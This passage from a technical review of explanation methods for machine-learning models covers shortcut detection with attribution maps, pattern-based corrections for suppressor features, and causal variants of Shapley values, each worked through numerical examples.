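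After the change, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermarked area *less* importance when the watermark was present, for all three types of training. Integrated gradients did the same for confounded and balanced training, but showed no clear change for networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge filter still gave the watermark more importance. Deconvolution never multiplies by the pixel's value, so brightness doesn't directly scale its scores, but they may follow edges.

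These results are consistent with integrated gradients working as defined. The method compares the image with a baseline, and bright pixels differ from a black baseline much more than dark ones do. If the baseline were recoded along with the image, so that it still represented black, the scores for an equivalent model would stay the same. The problem is that most people who look at an importance map want to know which parts of the picture matter to the model, and don't have a black image in mind.

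A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images. The researchers used 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each group and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version again relied on the shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.97 on confounded test images to 0.64 on balanced ones.

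A dark picture was as good a sign of an animal as a bright one was of a vehicle, so darkening and brightening should both have raised the importance of lightness if the scores measured how informative it was. With four of the five methods, brightening raised its importance and darkening lowered it, for every type of training. In this test, only deconvolution responded to what the networks had learned. After confounded training, it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and otherwise it showed no noticeable difference.

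### How much the scores still reveal

The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it pools stamped and unstamped photographs. The watermark's role in training should make little difference for the unstamped photographs, and pooling also brings in the large variation between the two groups. For the stamped photographs alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variance, depending on the method.

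This is still too little for a reliable diagnosis. Suppose someone has to guess from the watermark's relative importance in one stamped photograph whether the training was confounded or balanced. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the best cut-off gives the right answer about 64% of the time with integrated gradients and 69% with LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy would probably be lower with maps from a single network, because the published values are averages over five. The user would also have to know what values to expect from balanced training, and developers who don't yet suspect the watermark have no such reference.

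In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human user with a classifier, which can extract more information from the maps. For each of three planted artefacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using the maps of 140 of these networks, then tested it on the other 60. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple images and 99% to 100% on another. In the second set, it was almost always right even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the artefact, where people would see nothing suspicious.

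So the maps depend on what the model has learned. But Cardozo and colleagues had to train their classifier on many networks whose dependence on the artefact was already known. A hospital with one model and an unknown artefact has no such networks to train a classifier on.

Another limit of the watermark study is that it uses absolute values. If half of the watermark's pixels have a score of +3 and the other half −3, their effects cancel, but their absolute values still average 3. A network with balanced training could have such a map if it uses some of the watermark's pixels to correct others. Summing the signed scores first might therefore separate the two types of training better. Many published maps, including those of the horse photographs, show the sign.

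Scores were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark, so novelty seems to matter as well as salience. These high scores may partly be correct as a description of the output, because the watermark did affect it. The networks' AUC was 0.90 on unstamped photographs and 0.85 when half of the photographs had a watermark. The study tested whether scores reveal an association with the target and found that they don't, but some scores may still correctly describe effects on the output.

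The researchers used one type of network and the default settings for the explanation methods. Other networks or settings might give different results, although many users also rely on the defaults. The study also didn't control how informative the animals themselves were. A watermark might stand out more clearly when it is the only clue, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

The horse photographs suggest that salience does not explain everything. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider in a photograph with a clearly visible tag, and erasing the tag did not change the output or the map much. The comparison with the Fisher vector classifier is imperfect because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for the two models. But a method that responded only to salience would have highlighted the tag for the network too.

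Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before anyone relies on it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature. The cat and dog experiment suggests a second test, with a model for which the same feature was useless. A method that highlights the feature in both tests is of little use for finding out whether the real model relies on that feature.

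### Shortcuts confirmed by other means

Researchers have also used maps to find shortcuts that they could then confirm without a map. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied models that learn from images without labels for a particular task. Developers often build classifiers on top of such models, so one flaw can spread to many applications. To find out why a model treats two images as similar, the researchers used BiLRP, a version of LRP that attributes the similarity to pairs of features, one from each image.

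One of the models was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed much of the similarity to a logo in the lower left corner of both. Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a logo into every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, so that its presence no longer indicated the kind of truck. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a modest drop that confirms the logo affected its predictions.

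For the same two photographs, the maps of two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, highlighted the trucks and not the logo. Salience alone cannot explain the difference from CLIP, because the photographs and the explanation method were the same. CLIP plausibly relies more on lettering because text in a picture often helps to match the picture with a caption.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. In photographs of fish, their maps highlighted the people holding the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by keeping only the pictures that contained people and rebalancing the kinds of fish. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. This test provides weaker evidence than inserting a logo does, because pictures with people may differ in other ways, such as how large the fish appears.

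The researchers found a potentially more dangerous case in chest X-rays. They combined 2,597 images without COVID-19 from one source with 535 images from a mixed collection, and trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the first source correctly, but in the mixed collection it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the images without the disease. BiLRP attributed the similarity between COVID-19 images to written annotations on the X-rays. The error rates confirm that the classifier was unreliable but do not prove that the annotations were the cause. Erasing the annotations and running the model again would test that directly.

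A shortcut can also be invisible to someone looking at the image. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple factory inspection program that flags a product as defective if its image differs too much from images of sound products. They used a version of LRP that divides importance among coarse and fine patterns as well as among pixels. Most of the importance went to real defects, but some went to very fine patterns in the irrelevant background. The researchers suspected that the program would fail without these patterns, so they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out fine detail. The share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved.

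## Corrections based on association with the target

The pattern takes away a suppressor's score by replacing each weight with a covariance. Haufe and colleagues proposed it in their 2013 paper on brain recordings, which has the example of two sensors, $x_1 = y + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The best model is $\hat y = x_1 - x_2$, with weights of 1 and −1. To get the pattern, an analyst runs the model on the data and then works backwards, fitting a straight line that predicts each feature from the output. The slope of the line is the feature's score:

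$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}$$

In the example, the output equals $y$. If $y$ and the heartbeat $d$ are independent and each have variance 1, the slope is 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. This means that when the output is one unit higher, the first sensor's average reading is also one unit higher, while the second sensor's average reading is the same.

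Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features gives the same result:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights, and the correction changes nothing.

Haufe and colleagues tested the pattern on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, using the layout of signal and disturbance that later became the *Scrutinizing XAI* benchmark. The weights of a plain logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the true map of the signal, and regularization raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns all correlated between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true map, even though the weights they came from looked very different.

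They also analysed a real recording from 59 electrodes on the head of a person resting with closed eyes. Electricity spreads smoothly through the head, so a single source in the brain should produce a smooth map on the scalp. Each of the five patterns they examined could be explained almost perfectly by a single source, with correlations of at least 0.96. For the corresponding weights, the correlations were at most 0.56.

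The pattern has two limits that matter for the later corrections. First, for ordinary least-squares regression, a feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target, so the analyst could calculate the pattern from the data without a model. Second, the suppressor's score is zero only if the model removes the disturbance properly. If a poor model uses only the first sensor, so that $\hat y = x_1$, its output contains the heartbeat. The second sensor then gets a score of 0.5, although the model ignores it and it is unrelated to the target. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

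### Additive models

A covariance measures only straight-line relationships. If both a very low and a very high body temperature raise a patient's risk, temperature can have zero covariance with the output and still be highly informative. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark and colleagues extend the pattern to generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is a GAM. People often call GAMs interpretable because they can look at every curve, but a suppressor can also have a steep curve. In the earlier example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age, the curve for age would fall, and a doctor might conclude that old age protects against the disease.

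The correction, called PatternGAM, treats the height of each curve as a new feature. If $f_i(x_i)$ is the height of feature $i$'s curve for a given patient, and $g(\hat y)$ is the sum of all the curves, the score is

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f_i(x_i),\, g(\hat y)\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(g(\hat y)\bigr)}$$

A U-shaped curve for temperature is high for both cold and feverish patients, so its height varies with the output and temperature gets a positive score.

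These scores are hard to compare because the curves can have any scale. Clark and colleagues therefore also fit a logistic regression with the height of one curve as its only input, and use the result to redraw the curve as $b_i f_i(x_i) + d_i$. For a feature with no association with the target, $b_i$ is zero and the new curve is flat. Unlike the original curves, the redrawn curves satisfy the statistical association property (SAP), which allows a non-zero score only for features associated with the target.

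On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual reading of the curves. The measure was a version of the earth mover's distance, which is the effort needed to move the importance from where a method placed it to where it belongs. Clark and colleagues changed the distance so that it doesn't penalize a method for leaving out part of a shape, since a model may not need the whole shape.

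They also applied PatternGAM to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and to the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. In both, it separated information about the target from suppression effects that would mislead someone reading the ordinary curves. For predicting death in MIMIC-IV, they distinguish three kinds of feature:

- A "classical suppressor" affects the output but is not informative about death.
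- A "negative suppressor" is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction, as with body mass index in the diabetes simulation by Martin and Haufe.
- An "indirect cause" predicts death on its own, but the model hardly uses it alongside the other features.

PatternGAM starts from the curves the model learned, but other curves may represent the same model. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several ways this can happen and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable. In the earlier example of a copied feature, the models $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ always give the same output. Redrawing gives $x_1$ the same curve in both versions, because $b_i$ adjusts for scale and sign. But the curve for $x_2$ is flat in the first version, and it stays flat when multiplied by any number. If the two features are informative,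 $x_2$ therefore gets a score of zero in the first version and the same score as $x_1$ in the second. Redrawing also does not help if the curves differ in shape.

### Explaining one prediction

Neural networks have no separate curve for each feature. An early extension of the pattern to them, PatternNet, comes from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), but it did poorly on most of the non-linear XAI-TRIS tasks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, take a different route. Their method, PatternLocal, corrects an existing explanation of a single prediction:

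1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by dividing an image into patches.
2. Use LIME, a SHAP variant or the gradient to get a linear model that imitates the network near this input.
3. Run the linear model on the training data, giving more weight to cases that resemble the input.
4. Calculate the weighted covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide it by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

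They use the linear model's output instead of the recorded target in the last step, because using the target would produce an explanation of the task rather than the network.

Their example has two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor $x_3$ scores as high as $x_1$. But in the linear model with these weights, $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, the disturbance cancels, leaving $s_1 + 2s_2$. The covariance of $x_3$ with this output is zero, and if the signals have a variance of 1, the corrected scores are (1, 2, 0).

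This calculation gives every case the same weight, but the method is supposed to give more weight to similar cases. Among cases that resemble each other on all three features, the features are less correlated, so the correction changes the scores less. If the disturbance also has a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the chosen case, the scores are proportional to 0.58, 0.92 and 0.17. The suppressor's score has fallen from half of the largest score to 18% of it. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach those of the gradient. A wider neighbourhood removes more of the suppressor's score but makes the explanation less specific to the case.

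Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with other explanation methods and edge filters on XAI-TRIS. PatternLocal was clearly the best in the task where two shapes have matching or opposite brightness. It also beat the other explanation methods when the shapes could appear anywhere, but with smoothed noise in the background it did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. Edge filters have an advantage on these images because the shapes have sharp outlines. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no clear edges, the filters failed in the published examples, while PatternLocal's map matched the lesions better than LIME's. The researchers tuned each method's settings on validation images for which they knew the right answer. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital could not tune the methods this way on real scans.

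PatternLocal needs training examples similar to the case being explained, and a given feature has to mean roughly the same thing in all of them. In aligned medical scans, the same pixel usually shows the same part of the body, but in ordinary photographs it may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the method on brain recordings of people imagining movements and found the explanations physiologically plausible.

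### Concepts inside a network

Researchers also use weights to study how a network represents a concept, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin. They record the activations in one layer, train a linear classifier to tell images with a band-aid from images without one, and take the classifier's weights as the direction of the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that these weights also depend on anything that helps the classifier cancel unrelated variation. They use the pattern instead, which for a concept that is either present or absent is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

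To check whether the pattern or the classifier's weights gave the right direction, they added or removed a concept in individual images and measured how the activations changed. The pattern was closer to this change in every convolutional layer of the network, for all three datasets. The weights were better for detecting whether an image contained the concept.

The choice of direction matters when developers try to remove a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset, then retrained networks with a penalty for responding to changes in the timestamp's direction. When every test image had a timestamp, one network's accuracy was 54% before the correction. It rose to at most 60% with directions taken from classifier weights, and to 73% with the pattern. But on images without timestamps, the pattern reduced that network's accuracy from 84%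 to 76%, while the other directions reduced it by no more than two points. For real band-aids, the choice of direction made almost no difference to its accuracy.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the same distinction to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many components. The encoder, which measures how strongly a component is present, works like the weights, and the decoder, which writes the component back into the activations, works like the pattern. Deleting the weight direction disables one particular detector, while deleting the pattern direction removes the linear information about the concept.

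### Combining use and association

A pattern and a set of weights give different information, so an analyst can learn more from both than from either one. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) divides features into four classes, based on whether a feature is associated with the target on its own and whether it improves the best possible prediction when all the other features are available.

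For example, suppose an experimenter decides at random whether to play a tone and records four things about the listener's brain. The first is how alert the person was beforehand. The second is activity in a hearing area, which depends on the tone and on that earlier alertness. The third is activity in another area, which responds only to the hearing area. The fourth is activity in an area that controls the toes, which has no connection with the tone or the other three measurements.

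| Feature | Associated on its own | Helps alongside the others | What follows if the target was randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing area | Yes | Yes | It is an effect of the tone |
| Second area | Yes | No | It is an indirect effect |
| Earlier alertness | No | Yes | It is not an effect, but provides context |
| Toe area | No | No | It is neither an effect nor context |

Alertness is a suppressor here. It helps an analyst judge whether high activity in the hearing area is due to the tone. Once the analyst knows the hearing area's activity, the second area adds no information. A feature is "indirect" only relative to the other recorded features, so the label could change if the experimenter measured something else.

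Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to an experiment in which 18 men either rested or planned to reach for a target. Their analysis suggested that the instruction to plan had a direct effect on rhythms in sensorimotor or visual areas. Some other regions, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared to respond only because of activity elsewhere in the brain.

The conclusions are weaker when the target comes after the features and nobody randomised anything, as when a model predicts death from hospital records. A feature that is associated with the target and adds information to the other features may then be a cause, or it may share a hidden cause with the target. A feature that is associated with the target but adds nothing to the others is not a direct cause, and it may not be an indirect one either. For example, grey hair is associated with heart disease and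 adds nothing once we know a person's age, but it does not cause heart disease, even indirectly. The scores alone therefore don't justify the label "indirect cause" in the MIMIC-IV analysis.

The rules assume that no associations cancel exactly. They also assume that the analyst can test independence reliably, which is difficult with limited data. If all the variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so a linear model and its pattern are enough to apply the rules.

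### Objections to the association requirement

The SAP requires a score of zero for the listener's alertness even though the best model uses it, so one can object that the score hides how the model works. Weichwald and colleagues, writing before the SAP had a name, defend features of this kind. They think it is useful that prediction models can find these features, and prefer to say that they provide "brain state context" rather than call them confounds. They mention an earlier study in which gamma oscillations, which are fast brain waves, were such a feature. Assuming that no relevant variable was missing, its researchers concluded that gamma oscillations affect another brain rhythm, a lead that a score of zero would have hidden.

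Clark and colleagues reply that users do not read a suppressor's score as a note about context, and may reject a good model as unfair, spend time on a useless hypothesis, or try to change the outcome by changing the suppressor. This is a good reason not to present the score as a measure of relevance to the target, but not a reason to hide it from developers. A technician about to move the second sensor in the heartbeat example needs to know that the model depends on it, and the pattern does not show this. The pattern can also give a nonzero value to a feature that the model does not use. In the earlier example of a mediator, $X$ has a weight of zero but still varies with the output. Someone who wants to know how the model works therefore also needs the weights or another measure of the effect on the output.

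A more serious difficulty arises when features are informative only together, like the two switches that control a lamp in an earlier example. In numbers, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with the same probability, and let

$$y = x_1 x_2$$

Whatever the value of $x_1$, $y$ is 1 half the time, and the same is true for $x_2$. Any method with the SAP must therefore give both a score of zero, as if they were irrelevant. (The values matter. If the features were 0 or 1, the product could be 1 only when $x_1$ is 1, so $x_1$ would be informative on its own.)

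One solution is to score $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair. GAMs can include a surface for two features, and the height of their surface correlates perfectly with $y$. PatternGAM has rules for handling such pairs. But scoring larger combinations becomes impractical, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

PatternLocal is another solution, but it gives up the strict form of the SAP. In the example with two signals and a disturbance, none of the three features is associated with the class on its own, yet the corrected scores for the chosen case were (1, 2, 0). Near that case, $s_2$ is usually positive, so a higher $s_1$ makes one class more likely. The method can therefore assign importance to features that work together while reducing the suppressor's score. Martin and Haufe also drop the restriction to single features, but they use a causal graph to decide which combinations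 should count.

Others may reply that a feature's association with the target given the other features is worth measuring. In his thesis *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, König (2023) argues that the word "interpretability" covers incompatible goals, and that each goal needs its own requirements. One method he covers, conditional feature importance, replaces a feature's values with plausible ones given all the other features and measures how much worse the predictions become. This shows what the feature adds to the information the model already has.

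Conditional importance is the right quantity for some decisions. Suppose a clinic that measures glucose is deciding whether to also ask patients what they ate for breakfast. In the example by Martin and Haufe, breakfast has no association with diabetes, but knowing about it makes the diagnosis much more accurate, so the clinic should ask. Requiring breakfast to score zero would lead to the wrong decision. Conditional importance is less suitable for a researcher looking for anything related to the disease. If two columns are exact copies, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both score zero even if they are the best predictors in the data. The pattern would be nonzero for both.

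König's position seems the most reasonable. The SAP is a sensible requirement for a score meant to show which features carry information about the target by themselves. The examples of breakfast, the copied columns and the product of two features show why it cannot be a requirement for every score. When a single number is published as "importance", readers have to guess which association it measures.

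### Causes, effects and confounded features

Even a perfect measure of association cannot show whether a feature is a cause of the target, an effect of it, or confounded with it. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. This could be because $X$ affects $Y$, because $Y$ affects $X$, or because a hidden variable affects both. In all three cases, the best model is $\hat y = 0.5X$, and the covariance of $X$ with the output is 0.5. But raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by half a unit in the first case and does not change $Y$ in the other two. Conditional importance does not help, because there are no other features to condition on.

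The corrections therefore leave many of the misleading scores from earlier examples in place. PatternGAM would not remove the falling curve for asthma in the pneumonia model, because patients with asthma did die less often. A copyright tag that appears mostly on horse photographs also passes the association test.

Haufe and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for brain recordings. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will usually also highlight the places where the other is active. The processes may be linked in the brain, or the experimenter may have presented two stimuli together that trigger them separately. Haufe and colleagues write that no analysis of the data can distinguish these explanations. The experimenter can distinguish them by presenting the two stimuli independently.

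## Importance scores that use a causal graph

An analyst who knows the causal graph can build it into the importance score. Several methods do this with Shapley values. They differ in whether they explain the model's output or the real outcome, and in whether they set the features to their values or only observe them.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why setting a feature and observing it give different answers. A model predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. Age affects education, and education affects seniority. To score education, a Shapley calculation needs the expected salary of someone known only to have a degree. The marginal version draws this person's seniority from all employees, which ignores the degree's effect on seniority. The conditional version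 draws both seniority and age from employees with degrees, as if getting a degree could change a person's age. Setting education with the do-operator changes seniority but not age.

### Putting causes first

The simplest method keeps the conditional expectation of the output and changes only the orderings. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, define the score as

$$\phi_j = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S_\pi \cup \{j\}) - v(S_\pi)\bigr], \qquad v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

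where $\pi$ is an ordering of the features and $S_\pi$ contains the features that come before $j$ in it. An ordinary Shapley value gives every ordering the same weight $w(\pi)$. Frye and colleagues give no weight to orderings in which a known effect comes before its cause, and equal weight to the rest. A cause then gets credit for everything its value reveals about the output, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. In the earlier example of a copied feature, each copy had a conditional score of 2. If we know that one is the cause of the other, the cause gets all 4 points.

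The analyst doesn't need the whole causal graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, native country and race come causally before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses. Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy, which is more than it seems because always guessing the more common class would be right 76% of the time.

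For a fairness check, they reverse the order and start with features that could justify a difference between groups, so a sensitive attribute such as gender gets credit only for what those features leave unexplained.

### Setting features in the world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orderings and change the expectation instead:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

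Janzing and colleagues started from the same expression but derived marginal Shapley values, because they intervened on the model's inputs, which don't affect each other. Heskes and colleagues intervened on the real-world features, so anything those features affect changes too.

They compare the methods on a model that ignores one of its two features. Suppose the model is $f = x_2$, both features have a mean of zero, and $x_2$ averages half of $x_1$. For a case with $x_1 = 4$, the unused feature $x_1$ gets these scores:

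| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden variable affects both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An example of the first row is a model that predicts bike rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Changing the season would change the temperature and therefore the output, so a causal score for the season should not be zero. In the third row, the features might be obesity and sleep apnoea with a shared genetic cause. Setting $x_1$ then does not change the output, but the asymmetric score is still 1. This is because the score is computed by observing features rather than setting them, and the causal graph gives no order for these two.

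In the first row, the causal score is half the asymmetric one because it also counts the ordering in which $x_2$ comes first and changing $x_1$ has no further effect. Heskes and colleagues think either score can be reasonable, depending on the context, but they point out a weakness of restricting the orderings. In the example of the lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up, each switch normally scores 25 percentage points if the lamp is on. If the analyst adds an arrow from the first switch to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 50 even when the first switch has no effect on the second, whereas the causal scores stay at 25.

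Heskes and colleagues also divide each score into a direct part, from changing the feature alone, and an indirect part, from the changes this causes in other features. The season's score is entirely indirect, so its marginal Shapley value is zero.

The R and Python package *shapr* calculates both asymmetric and causal scores from a partial ordering. Users can group features that they can't order. For causal scores, they must also state whether the associations within each group come from confounding or from the features affecting each other.

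### From the output to the outcome

Asymmetric and causal scores explain the model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the output with the real outcome $Y$. Their do-Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl\{E[Y \mid do(x_{S \cup \{j\}})] - E[Y \mid do(x_S)]\bigr\}$$

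Each difference is the average change in the outcome if somebody sets feature $j$ to its actual value after setting the features in $S$ to theirs. Jung and colleagues prove that this is the only score with four properties:

- The scores add up to the expected outcome when all the features are set, measured from the overall average.
- A feature that has no effect on the outcome in any context gets zero.
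- Two features that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- The sum of the scores for any group of features approximates the effect of setting that group, in a weighted least-squares sense.

Their motivating example is the subscription company from the SHAP documentation, except that here the company has recorded how much each customer needs the product. In simulations with three features, they compared feature rankings with the true do-Shapley ranking. The rank correlation was between 0.8 and 1.0, depending on the graph, for an estimator based on double machine learning, and between −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. The estimator was given the correct graph, so the results show how far conditional Shapley values can be from do-Shapley values, but not how well an analyst would do without the correct graph.

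Janzing, who had argued for marginal Shapley values, and several co-authors proposed a score for a different purpose in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020). It measures how much of the uncertainty about the outcome originates at each variable. They write every variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term $N_j$, and then express the outcome entirely through these noise terms. The score averages the difference

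$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid N_S)] - E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid N_S, N_j)]$$

over orderings of the noise terms, including that of $Y$. In the earlier mediator example, $M = X + e_1$ and $Y = M + e_2$, so $Y = X + e_1 + e_2$. If each term has variance 1, then $X$ and $M$ each contribute 1 to the outcome's variance of 3, and the remaining 1 comes from the outcome's own noise. If $M$ were an exact copy of $X$, it would contribute nothing, although setting $M$ would still change $Y$. In the same way, a train that is late only because it waited for another late train adds no delay of its own.

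The causal reading of this score relies on an unusual experiment that randomises each variable while imitating its normal dependence on its causes, so the joint distribution doesn't change. According to Jung and colleagues, the method also needs to reconstruct the noise values from the data. The reconstructed values depend on the assumed functions, because different functions can fit the same data with different noise terms.

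Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, to remove collider bias. The method sets the features in $S$, which they call the context, but only observes the feature it scores. The table compares the terms that the five methods average.

| Method | Term for feature $j$ | Explains | Features in $S$ | Feature $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | $E[f \mid x_S, x_j] - E[f \mid x_S]$ | Output | Observed | Observed |
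| Causal | $E[f \mid do(x_S, x_j)] - E[f \mid do(x_S)]$ | Output | Set | Set |
| do-Shapley | $E[Y \mid do(x_S, x_j)] - E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$ | Outcome | Set | Set |
| Intrinsic contribution | Drop in the variance of $Y$ on learning $N_j$ | Uncertainty of the outcome | Noise known | Noise known |
| cc-Shapley | $E[Y \mid x_j, do(x_S)] - E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$ | Outcome | Set | Observed |

### The breakfast example

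In the glucose test, carbohydrate and diabetes both raise the reading, and neither affects the other. Take a patient who ate 20 g of carbohydrate and has a reading of 125. The best model predicts a 95.5% probability of diabetes, compared with an average of 15%, so there are 80.5 percentage points to explain. The methods divide them as follows:

| Method | Carbohydrate | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional (no graph) | +44.1 | +36.4 |
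| Asymmetric | 0 | +80.5 |
| Causal | +36.6 | +43.9 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Intrinsic contribution | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +36.4 |

Both the conditional score and the causal score make a small breakfast look like a sign of diabetes. Setting only the glucose level to 125 would leave patients' breakfasts unchanged and give an average output of 22.3%. Setting breakfast to 20 g as well raises the output to 95.5%. This increase correctly describes how the model responds to breakfast, but it is misleading about diabetes.

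do-Shapley gives zero to both features because neither causes diabetes. Whatever patients ate that morning, and whatever anyone did to their glucose level, 15% of them would have the disease. The intrinsic contributions are also zero, because all the uncertainty about diabetes originates in the variable itself.

Diagnosis often means predicting a disease from its effects, such as symptoms and test results. Researchers call this anti-causal prediction. A model can do it very accurately even if no feature has any effect on the target. The original do-Shapley method excludes this case by requiring the target to come last in the causal order. Parafita and colleagues instead give a score of zero to every feature that does not affect the target. Those scores are correct for someone looking for a treatment, but they don't show a doctor which test result points to diabetes.

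Only the asymmetric method and cc-Shapley give credit to glucose and none to carbohydrate. In the asymmetric method, carbohydrate has to come before glucose because it affects glucose, and it gets no credit because on its own it carries no information about diabetes. Martin and Haufe show that this method is not reliable for anti-causal problems. Suppose a disease raises $M$, which in turn raises $X$. The ordering puts $M$ first, so $X$ adds nothing and its score is zero. If the arrows ran the other way, from $X$ through $M$ to the disease, $X$ would come first and get credit for all the information it carries about the disease on its own. With cc-Shapley, $X$ gets half of that amount in both cases.

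The cc-Shapley score for glucose averages two changes in the probability of diabetes. Without context, a reading of 125 lowers the probability from 15% to 7.3%. With breakfast set to 20 g of carbohydrate, the same reading raises it from 15% to 95.5%. Information about breakfast still counts, but it contributes to the score for glucose because it removes noise from the glucose reading. Both terms are zero for carbohydrate. The first is zero because breakfast alone is uninformative about diabetes, and the second because setting the glucose level cuts the arrows into glucose, which then no longer acts as a collider.

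Because cc-Shapley treats the scored feature differently from its context, its scores in general don't divide the prediction among the features. Here they add up to 36.4 points, not 80.5.

### Why a cc-Shapley value is not a causal effect

Because cc-Shapley only observes the feature it scores, any association between that feature and the outcome can count, including one that comes from a common cause. The three worlds of the yield model show what follows from this. In all of them the model is $x_1 - x_2$, but $x_2$ is haze in world A, harmful pests in world B, and pests in world C that do no damage but avoid good soil. With the correct graph for each world, the score of $x_2$ for a field with $x_2 = 2$ is:

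| | A: haze | B: harmful pests | C: harmless pests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | −2 | 0 |

cc-Shapley removes the suppressor's score but does not separate the two kinds of pest. A farmer deciding whether to spray needs the do-Shapley value, or simply the effect of the pests.

Recording the confounder doesn't fully solve this problem. In the intensive care example, doctors gave a useless drug mostly to severely ill patients. For a severely ill patient who got the drug, cc-Shapley averages 9 points without context and zero with severity set. The drug therefore scores 4.5 points, although its do-Shapley value is zero.

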